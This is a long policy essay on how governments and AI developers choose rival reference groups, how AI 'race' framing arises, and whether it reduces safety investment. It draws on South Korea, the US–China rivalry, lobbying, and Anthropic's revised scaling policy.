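# National Reference Groups, AI Race Framing and Safety Investment

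## Reference groups, relative standing and safety investment

A national reference group is the set of countries against which a government measures its own performance. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments have some freedom to choose this group, and can compare themselves with the United States, China, a neighbour or countries of their own size. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a similar choice among their competitors. Politicians and company heads often call this competition a race, and many researchers fear that people who believe they are in a race will put less effort into making AI systems safe. If these researchers are right, the choice of rival could affect how much care a country's developers and regulators take.

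South Korea shows how much a country's relative standing in AI depends on which rivals it is compared with. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five notable AI models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States, 30 from China, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Korean news coverage made both comparisons. OhmyNews' *영국·프랑스도 제쳤다... 한국, '주목할 만한 AI 모델' 보유국 세계 3위* said in its headline that South Korea had overtaken Britain and France, and included the science ministry's comment that the country was on course to join the world's top three AI powers. The Dong-A Ilbo's *South Korea advances in global AI race* (2026) cited an industry official who considered third place meaningful but said narrowing the gap with the top two remained a key task.

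A country's rank also depends on which countries it is compared with. In November 2026, South Korea ranked tenth of 70 countries in a Swiss business school's table of digital and AI competitiveness, but fourth among countries with more than 20 million people, according to The Korea Times' *Korea climbs 8 spots to rank 10th in global digital, AI competitiveness* (2026). Six of the nine countries ahead of it in the full table are too small for the second list.

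Herald Business' *World's top HBM maker, but still chasing the AI big leagues* reports that the government has made joining an "AI G3" with the United States and China a core national goal, and 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* ties a record AI budget to the same ambition. To hold third place, the government only has to stay ahead of countries like Britain and France, which it does comfortably by model count. But it is 45 models short of the United States, so aiming to draw level would probably create a greater sense of urgency, even though the country's capability is the same under either goal.

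### Standing, position and the perceived gap

The idea of a reference group comes from sociology. Herbert Hyman found in 1942 that how people judge their own status depends on the group they compare themselves with, and Robert K. Merton's 1949 book on social theory made the concept standard. In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people compare themselves with others to reduce uncertainty about their own opinions and abilities, and that they prefer others of roughly similar ability. These ideas may not apply well to states, because a science ministry, a defence ministry and a parliament may each have a different rival in mind, and an official may name one rival in public while watching another.

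An actor's relative standing is how far it is ahead of or behind its reference group, or whether it is level with it. The actor ahead is the leader and the actor behind is the laggard. An actor's absolute position covers its own capabilities, benefits from AI and exposure to risk, regardless of what its rivals have. South Korea's five models would be just as useful to its hospitals and factories whether the United States had released 10 models or 500. Some governments may still judge their benefits by how much more or less a rival receives. Political scientists call benefits judged this way relative gains, and theorists have expressed them in a formula.

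People act on the perceived gap, which can differ from the measured one. In 2024 the Stanford list included no South Korean models, and the government raised concerns. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that the institute later explained it had collected data largely on English- and Chinese-language models. Some of the rise from zero to five models may therefore reflect better counting.

### A race and the talk of a race

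Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that someone wins and others lose. The framing can exist without an actual race, and vice versa. In an early paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual competitive race to develop AI. The harms they expected included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the narrative also reflected real shifts in strategy. Industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers, and states such as China were announcing ambitions of global leadership. The frame was already widespread by then. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million press articles from 2012 to 2020 and found that competition was the most common of four framings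 of AI, ahead of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work.

Some harms require an actual race, but others can result from race rhetoric alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers a contest in which all parties, presumably the United States and China, place enormous value on being first to build an AI system far beyond human ability. Such a race would probably leave less time to work out how to keep the system under control. It would also draw time and money away from safety research, make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy. *Against the new space race* argues that space-race rhetoric leads people to see technology as a zero-sum game and pressures governments to regulate less. Both could happen in a country whose supposed rival was not competing at all.

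Whether a race exists depends partly on incentives. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people use the race to justify moving fast even when this greatly harms others, and to justify giving up on coordination with rivals. Both justifications require the incentives to have the structure of a race, which people racing does not by itself establish. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The paper then disputes the payoffs, arguing that advocates may overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

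It is also unclear whether the AI race has an endpoint. The US government's AI Action Plan invokes the space race, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another with no endpoint in view. Such companies still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

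*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the US–China race for dominance in significant respects a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and says that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The race framing can still have effects if it is wrong, and the Cambridge University essays covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* attribute its power more to its capacity to be self-fulfilling than to its accuracy.

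### From the choice of rival to the safety decision

The choice of rival affects safety only if a government or developer chooses a rival, perceives a gap between itself and that rival, frames the gap as part of a race, and changes its safety investment because of that framing. Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power or time it devotes to making AI systems safe, including the speed it gives up by testing longer or delaying a release.

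The choice of rival can shape a policy only if it comes first. An official who already wants lighter regulation or a bigger budget may pick whichever rival best supports the case. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that this is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But there is some evidence that officials' concern about China is sincere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces an account of private background conversations in which President Biden's senior officials kept returning to the need to stop China from getting there first.

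The perceived gap must, in turn, follow from the choice of rival, but the choice of measure can matter more. The United States leads China by 50 notable models to 30. Its best model outperformed China's by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), and China was ahead on publications, citations and patent output. An American official could honestly report a large lead, a tiny lead or a lag against the same country. The model count is also rough. It uses a list that the research organisation Epoch AI curates by hand, which Stanford HAI warns is not a census, and a model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there.

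A gap does not always lead to race framing. A government that knows it is behind can decide to buy, specialise or cooperate. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute for international affairs oiip, argues that only the United States and China are in a contest that the first to finish wins, and that other states are choosing between forms of managed dependency. South Korea aims for a place in the top three, a goal that leaves room for two other countries. A gap may also reduce safety investment without any race framing. A developer that fears for its market share might shorten its tests even if nobody there mentions a race.

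The safety decision has the best-developed arguments on both sides. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the pessimistic argument that companies under competitive pressure all invest less in safety than they would like, and that their relative positions hardly change because they all do it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same pressure in American policy, where both parties hold that the country must not lose to China and that regulation must therefore not hold it back. The clearest written evidence of such reasoning would be a competitor clause, a passage in a developer's safety policy that lets its commitments depend on what rivals do or how far ahead the developer is.

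However, Askell and colleagues list reasons for a profit-seeking company to invest in safety. Customers may pay more for safer products, accidents damage reputations, and courts and regulators can make carelessness expensive. Being first may also bring little benefit, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. They doubt that these incentives are strong enough in AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is.

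The size of the gap also matters. Askell and colleagues note that in a perpetual race, a leader far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, the laggard cuts corners when it is close to the leader and enmity is high. Enmity is how much worse an actor finds a rival's victory than its own. When the laggard is far behind or enmity is moderate, it holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. On these assumptions, a South Korea that compared itself with the United States, an ally with ten times as many AI models, would have little reason to gamble. An experiment supports part of the pessimistic case. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead in a simulated race were less likely to choose the unsafe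 option, and those behind had stronger incentives to take risks, although this result comes from exploratory analyses.

### Why safety investment is hard to measure

Theorists can define safety investment precisely. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe participant incurs a cost *c* > 0 and develops at speed 1, while an unsafe one incurs none and develops at speed *s* > 1. If *s* is 1.5, the unsafe participant takes eight months to do what takes the safe one a year, so the safe participant is four months slower in addition to bearing the cost *c*.

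Real developers have no such pair of numbers, and much of the cost of responsible development never appears in a safety budget. Askell and colleagues include in that cost data curation, testing, research into social effects, and the willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. They also count the performance a company gives up, for example by limiting a self-driving car's speed, and the revenue it loses by declining to build products such as certain kinds of facial recognition.

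The parts of safety investment can also move in different directions. A developer might double its safety staff in a year when its total workforce triples, and cut the testing of its new model from eight weeks to four. The safety share of its staff would then fall by a third, but a researcher who looked only at safety headcount would conclude that competition had not harmed safety. The budget of an AI safety institute (a public body that tests advanced AI models or researches their risks, whatever its official name) is easier to find than developers' figures, but it reveals little about what developers do.

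Forgone speed is even harder to measure, because one has to know when the model would otherwise have been released. Outsiders cannot easily tell a delay for safety tests from a delay caused by a chip shortage. Checking developers' claims is also becoming harder. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI warns that growing opacity limits researchers' ability to validate safety claims.

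Finally, some work serves both safety and capability. Training a chatbot to follow instructions improves the product and makes it less likely to do something its user doesn't want. Securing a model against theft protects the public from misuse and the company from copycats. A developer could classify spending on such work as safety or as product development, and a developer facing public criticism has an obvious reason to choose safety.

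### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show about the chain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | When a given gap and level of enmity make corner-cutting pay, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Whether real governments and developers fit the assumptions |
| Laboratory experiments | How people choose between safe and unsafe options when ahead or behind, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Whether ministries and company boards behave like the participants |
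| Surveys | Which rivals people name, who they think is ahead and whether they accept the race framing | What decision-makers then do |
| Public documents and speeches | Which rival officials and executives name, and how they frame the contest | Private motives, above all in Beijing, where scholars must infer intent from public messaging and rule changes, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes |
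| Spending and release records | Whether safety budgets, staff or testing time changed, and when | Whether a rival caused the change |
| Other races and industries | How competition and safety interacted in cases with a known outcome | Whether AI is similar enough |

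## Which countries governments compare themselves with

American officials compare their country with China. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", the White House argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems because "speed wins". Hegseth also stated that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, in which AI systems do not reliably do what people want.

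President Biden also saw China as the rival but drew a different conclusion about safety. In his farewell address in January 2025, he insisted that America, and not China, must lead the world in AI, but he also warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats. His executive order had required basic safety reporting from AI companies. President Trump rescinded it within days of taking office, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. Both presidents compared the United States with China, so that comparison alone cannot explain why one required safety reports and the other ended the requirement.

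American comparisons with China have become more prominent over time. A 2016 Obama White House report on AI and the economy mentioned China three times and discussed how Chinese students outperform Americans in mathematics. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's full 2021 report mentioned China 205 times, about six times as often relative to length. In a 2018 memo, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis urged Trump to adopt a national AI strategy, reportedly arguing that the United States was not keeping pace with China and other countries. Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI the following February. The comparison seems to have come before the policy in that case, though the timing does not prove that the memo caused the order.

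### China's unnamed rival

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, acknowledged in its 2017 AI plan that China was behind "developed countries". It wanted some Chinese AI technologies to lead the world by 2025, and China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Chinese planners rarely specify which developed countries they mean. In *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) coded the setting, characters and plot of 15 AI policy documents from Chinese ministries, regulators and state think tanks. They found almost no direct references to the United States or the EU. The exceptions were mostly lists of American and European policies on matters such as technical standards and ethics. Elsewhere, they had to infer from context which countries a phrase like "major developed countries" meant. They describe their results as preliminary.

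Officials can have a rival in mind without naming it. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs. His audience would probably have understood that he meant the United States.

China's more recent diplomacy uses a different standard. Within days of the American plan of July 2025, Beijing published a plan for global AI governance that called for multilateral standards, a role for the UN and fair access to the benefits of AI. In *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu treats the two plans as competing bids to write the rules, and points out that the Communist Party keeps tight control over AI at home. If she is right, China still wants to lead, but in this plan it measures leadership by influence over other countries' rules.

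### Europe and the countries outside the contest

The European Commission declared in April 2025 that it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compared government documents from the United States, China and the EU and concluded that the EU is more of a bystander to the contest between the other two. The EU does aim to lead on international norms and standards. Measuring leadership this way suits the EU, which produces far fewer notable models than the United States or China but has passed a comprehensive AI law.

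Other governments also have reasons to choose a comparison that suits them. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) notes that people often present the race as one between the United States and China, with little or no chance for anyone else to catch up. The think tank expects that defence spending and the wish for technological independence may soon challenge this view. Countries could compete by adopting and applying AI instead of chasing the most advanced models. Chatham House warns that they could also end up with incompatible national systems.

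South Korea aims for the top three, but *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes two regional bodies that have chosen differently. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) works with the United States on technical standards, engages with China's governance initiative, and builds skills and infrastructure with India, without adopting any one power's approach. The African Union demanded in 2022 that Africans set out their own ethics and policies for AI, and by 2024 it was calling for global rules that reflect the perspectives of the Global South.

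| Government or bloc | Rival or comparison | Measure | Position claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Size of the AI ecosystem, control of standards | Ahead, and intent on dominance |
| China, 2017 plan | "Developed countries" | Research, core technologies, industry | Behind, aiming to be the main innovation centre by 2030 |
| China, 2025 governance plan | No single rival | Influence over global rules | A rule-maker that speaks for cooperation |
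| European Union | United States and China | Norms and standards | An aspiring global leader |
| South Korea | United States and China above it, Britain and France below | Number of notable models | Third |
| ASEAN | None: it works with Washington, Beijing and Delhi | Ability to bring the powers together | Balanced between them |
| African Union | Powers that write rules without African input | A say in global governance | Co-author of the rules |

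A government that wants influence over the rules probably has less reason to cut its own safety rules than one that judges itself by how many models it produces. But the evidence for most of these aims comes from public documents, which governments write partly for foreign readers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe had made the fear of inferiority an essential motive for AI research. Governments are unlikely to admit to such a fear in their official strategies.

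### Arms race or innovation race

Official strategies contain more cooperation than the phrase "arms race" suggests. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter's *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* summarizes in German a study they wrote with Lambach on 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. They asked whether the papers fit an arms race or what they call a geopolitical innovation race, in which competitors also depend on one another.

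In an arms race as they define it, one side's gain is the other's loss, each state acts as a single unit, security is the motive and AI is a weapon. The papers fit this definition poorly. All three powers waver between zero-sum thinking and the hope of shared gains, and present themselves as coordinating networks of companies, universities and public bodies. Their motives include economic growth and status as well as security. The papers mention weapons, including "killer bees" in a Chinese document, but more often describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

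The differences between the three matter more for safety. American strategists tend to see success as gaining more than other countries, while the EU, with some exceptions, treats cooperation as a way for everyone to benefit. American papers praise risk-taking and learning from fast failure, whereas European papers emphasise regulation and liability throughout a system's life. Schmid and her co-authors warn that arms-race language could put speed ahead of safety, but they take this point from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper and do not test it. The strategy papers they cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and Trump's second term.

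In 2023 Lambach and colleagues called the "AI arms race" a misnomer. They thought it very unlikely that the powers would trap themselves in a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look like threats to the other. But in February 2026 the same three researchers reported that their results reinforced expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China.

They also identified status-seeking as a possible driver. A government may want advanced AI because great powers are supposed to have it, just as a space programme once marked a country as modern. Status is relative, so a better absolute position may not satisfy a government that seeks status.

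In the US Congress, the comparison with China has been used to support more than one argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. By coding passages from the hearings, Leach identified three widely shared beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the last belief AI nationalism.

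Some of her examples are straightforward race framing. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia asked senators to balance concerns about national security and misuse against preserving the American lead. But Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, cautioned them against copying China's state-driven regulation. He used China as an example of too much regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States must deregulate to keep up with China.

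Leach gives representative examples but no counts, so her study cannot show how often witnesses invoked China. It also probably overstates the industry's presence. She counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, but her list has 21 names, and she classes only eight of them solely as tech industry. The others include academics with company ties and former employees who had become critics.

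International organisations talk about rivalry much less. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by bodies including the UN, the OECD, NATO, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. They found that these bodies agreed on what AI governance should achieve, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, though they had expected competition between the great powers to split them. The bodies disagreed about methods. ASEAN, for example, wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the economies of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC rely on officials to make the final decision.

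Turbov does not explain how his team coded the documents, and he counts nine bodies but names eight. A bigger problem with reading the result as evidence against a race is that documents many governments have to approve tend to leave out whatever divides them. NATO has adopted ethical principles for AI, and its secretary general has spoken of "fierce competition", so agreement on principles can coexist with rivalry.

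### Is the race mainly Western?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, later objected to a strong version of the race story, in which the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a lasting advantage. He identifies several assumptions behind it, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, past some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

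*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out how this is supposed to happen. AI systems take over the work of AI research, so even a small lead grows faster and faster. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons and defences, such as missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence or cyberattacks that prevent retaliation. Finally, it forces every other country to stop its AI programme, by threat or attack. Anyone who believes this could justify a large sacrifice of safety for a lead of a few months.

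Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point make such an advantage possible. But he disputes the claim that the United States and China are already racing for it, and he believes this claim is promoted almost entirely in the West. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* similarly traces the idea to Western winner-takes-all capitalism.

Chinese policy provides some support for this view. The 15 documents that Lambach and his co-authors coded present AI mainly as a key technology for the economy, and much less often as a security issue. Turbov observes that Beijing judges leadership by how deeply AI is integrated into public services and industry, while Washington looks at computing power, company valuations and the performance of its best models.

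Spending also suggests that China does not expect the first superintelligence to decide its future, since a country that did would presumably spend more. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, and by a May 2025 estimate the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. But private investment excludes state funding, and American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, so its computing capacity may be a poor measure of its ambitions.

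The evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view comes mostly from statements by Chinese leaders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, collects many of them. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and foundational software, though he also warned of unprecedented risks. Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, described AI in the *People's Daily* as a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. Chinese companies responded to American export controls by stockpiling chips, using cloud services to get around the controls and speeding up their own innovation.

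This is good evidence that China is competing for technological leadership and that its leaders use race framing. It is much weaker evidence that they see the first superintelligence as a prize that would end the contest, because none of these officials describes it that way. The closest Chinese parallel is the e-commerce company Alibaba, whose chief executive has called AGI its primary objective, but a company's goal is not a national strategy. China's leaders could still have a stronger ambition that they have not stated publicly.

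A mistaken belief that another country is racing can become true. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country may treat the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and accelerate in response. On this account, American officials who wrongly believed in 2020 that China was racing for superintelligence could be right by 2030, partly because of their own actions in the meantime.

### The yardstick and the size of the gap

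Researchers have long warned against reading too much into rankings of the United States and China in AI. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) argued that publication counts could not show which country was ahead without an account of how research benefits each one. It also questioned whether it was meaningful to treat the two as independent competitors.

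Which country leads depends on the measure, as Stanford HAI's figures on models and patents showed. The United States leads by nearly twelve to one on private investment. A composite index combines such measures into one number, and its compilers decide which ones to include and how much weight each gets.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of measures matters. Suppose an index gives the leader 100 points on each measure and China a proportionate score. China would get about 97 points for its best model (taking at face value Stanford HAI's figure of a 2.7% American lead), 60 for its number of notable models (30 against America's 50) and 9 for private investment, an average of 55. Leaving out private investment would raise the average to 79, though both indexes would use accurate numbers.

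The gap in quality between the best American and Chinese models shrank quickly during 2024. Abiri cites Stanford figures from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Over 2024, the gap also fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 suggests that the lead then stopped shrinking, if the institute measured it the same way.

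A rating based on votes has no natural zero, so a lead of 1.7% does not mean that a model is 1.7% more capable. Users also vote for answers they like, and their votes are a poor guide to how well a model could plan a cyberattack or do scientific research. On tests like MMLU, two models that score close to the maximum will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work.

Policymakers can use a gap in months more easily, because they can compare it with the time a safety test takes. Arbel and Tokson give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. R1 used the same approach as o1, which was OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering.

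This measures how fast one company reproduced one publicly visible advance. It probably understates the American lead, since OpenAI must have had o1 working before releasing it, and the release showed competitors that the approach worked. It also doesn't measure the gap in computing power, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run.

### Must regulation yield to the race?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should weaken or postpone safety rules until it has secured its lead. Its supporters reason that the national security benefit of every month gained outweighs the risks that regulation would reduce. Senator Ted Cruz used the argument in May 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Developers have made similar arguments in submissions to the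 US government.

Abiri disputes three assumptions that he says the argument depends on: that the lead will last, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

His best evidence is about how long a lead lasts. The United States had far more money and computing power than China in 2024, but its lead in model quality still shrank. He attributes this partly to falling costs, as the price of using a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers also released about two-thirds of 2023's foundation models openly, and researchers carry what they know between employers and countries. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China.

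He relies more on analogy when discussing the cost of regulation. Studies of environmental rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and sometimes more innovation in cleaner technologies. AI rules may work differently, particularly if they delay a product in a market where models become outdated within months. On security, he argues that when a country rushes ahead, its rivals soon gain the same dangerous capabilities, and it has meanwhile dismantled its protections against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that nobody can control.

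Believers in the strong race story reply that past leads may have been short because people were still doing the research, and that a small lead could compound once AI systems do it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could then be decisive. Arbel and Tokson answer that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that chips, factories and electricity would limit even a self-improving system. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but these depend on manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy than software.

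Abiri's evidence can also support the other side, because a country that is only a few months ahead could lose its lead within months if it slowed down. The strength of this objection depends on how long safety rules delay developers. With a four-month lead, a developer that spent four extra weeks testing each model would lose about a quarter of it. That loss would not grow with each model if researchers could start on the next one during testing. Rules that slowed the research itself would shrink the lead more, because the delays would add up.

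It is harder to show that race framing weakens regulation. In the United States, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the ban never became law.

China also loosened its rules in July 2023, when regulators dropped a draft requirement for companies to obtain a licence before offering generative AI. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient rules may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. But the regulators kept strict content rules, security assessments and algorithm registration. Abiri describes the changes as narrow, aimed at protecting the speed of development without loosening ideological control. A government can evidently use race framing and still regulate heavily where it fears for its authority.

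The effect may be stronger on agreements between countries, since each side worries that a binding limit would restrain it more than its rival. American officials have rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it, and Beijing opposes any framework that might contain its progress. Governments signed a declaration at the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, but Abiri reads it as binding them only to meet again, and he blames the race framing for this. The framing is probably only part of the explanation, because governments also avoid binding limits on technologies where nobody speaks of a race.

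## Which rivals developers compare themselves with

Developers mostly watch other companies, usually in the same country, when they plan products, but they tend to talk about China when they address governments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did both in 2025. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan. Late that year, after Google's Gemini 3 model impressed users, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT first. To do this, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*.

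Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also describes its rivals differently to different audiences. It warned investors in the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. In a May 2026 policy paper, by contrast, Anthropic compared democracies with the Chinese Communist Party. It had told governments at the 2025 Paris summit that democracies needed to keep the lead.

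The prospectus is fairly good evidence of Anthropic's commercial worries because investors can sue a company that misleads them, although lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The policy paper is weaker evidence of the reasons for Anthropic's decisions, because the company wrote it to persuade.

Some Chinese companies belong to both sets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. Anthropic had been tracking DeepSeek for over a year. Chinese developers also compete on price. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 5.5. Vercel runs a platform that routes requests to different models. Open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, handled more than half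 of the platform's text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending.

An American developer might also have commercial reasons to treat China as a single rival. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. If one Chinese company fails, its customers can switch to another.

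### How the China comparison entered lobbying

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

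In its 2025 submission, OpenAI used the comparison with China to support all its proposals, including building data centres faster, getting the government to use more AI and loosening copyright restrictions on training data. These three would help OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. In its own submission that year, Anthropic used the comparison partly to argue for safety, asking the government to test models for national security risks as well as to tighten export controls.

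Opponents of safety laws have used the comparison with China too. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

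Companies that share a rival do not always want the same policy. Anthropic wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells those chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position matches its commercial interests.

Transformer shows that companies used the comparison to ask for things they would profit from. It is harder to tell whether the argument changed what officials did, since many already worried about China. Transformer also has ties to people in the debate. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the race story, and discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic.

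### The case that the threat is real

Anthropic argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries and to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. It believes democracies have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company urged tighter export controls in July 2026. It complained that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

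The argument about repression doesn't depend on the race having an end point, because a government that can monitor everyone endangers its citizens whether American models are two months or two years ahead. But the argument supports limits on what China can build more strongly than it supports less testing in California. The export controls Anthropic wants would also hold back companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, so its security motive is hard to separate from its commercial one.

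In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that developers should slow down. He warned that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI worse, but also that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. He seeks limits on the whole industry because companies compete with each other, and how strict he thinks those limits can be depends on competition with China.

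### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally tied the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its own models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the measures needed to keep the risk acceptable at each. Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its models outgrew its safeguards.

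Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment on 24 February. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but it gave up the commitment because it thought this outcome likely enough to prepare for.

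People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change, says the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, though this does not require it to pause.

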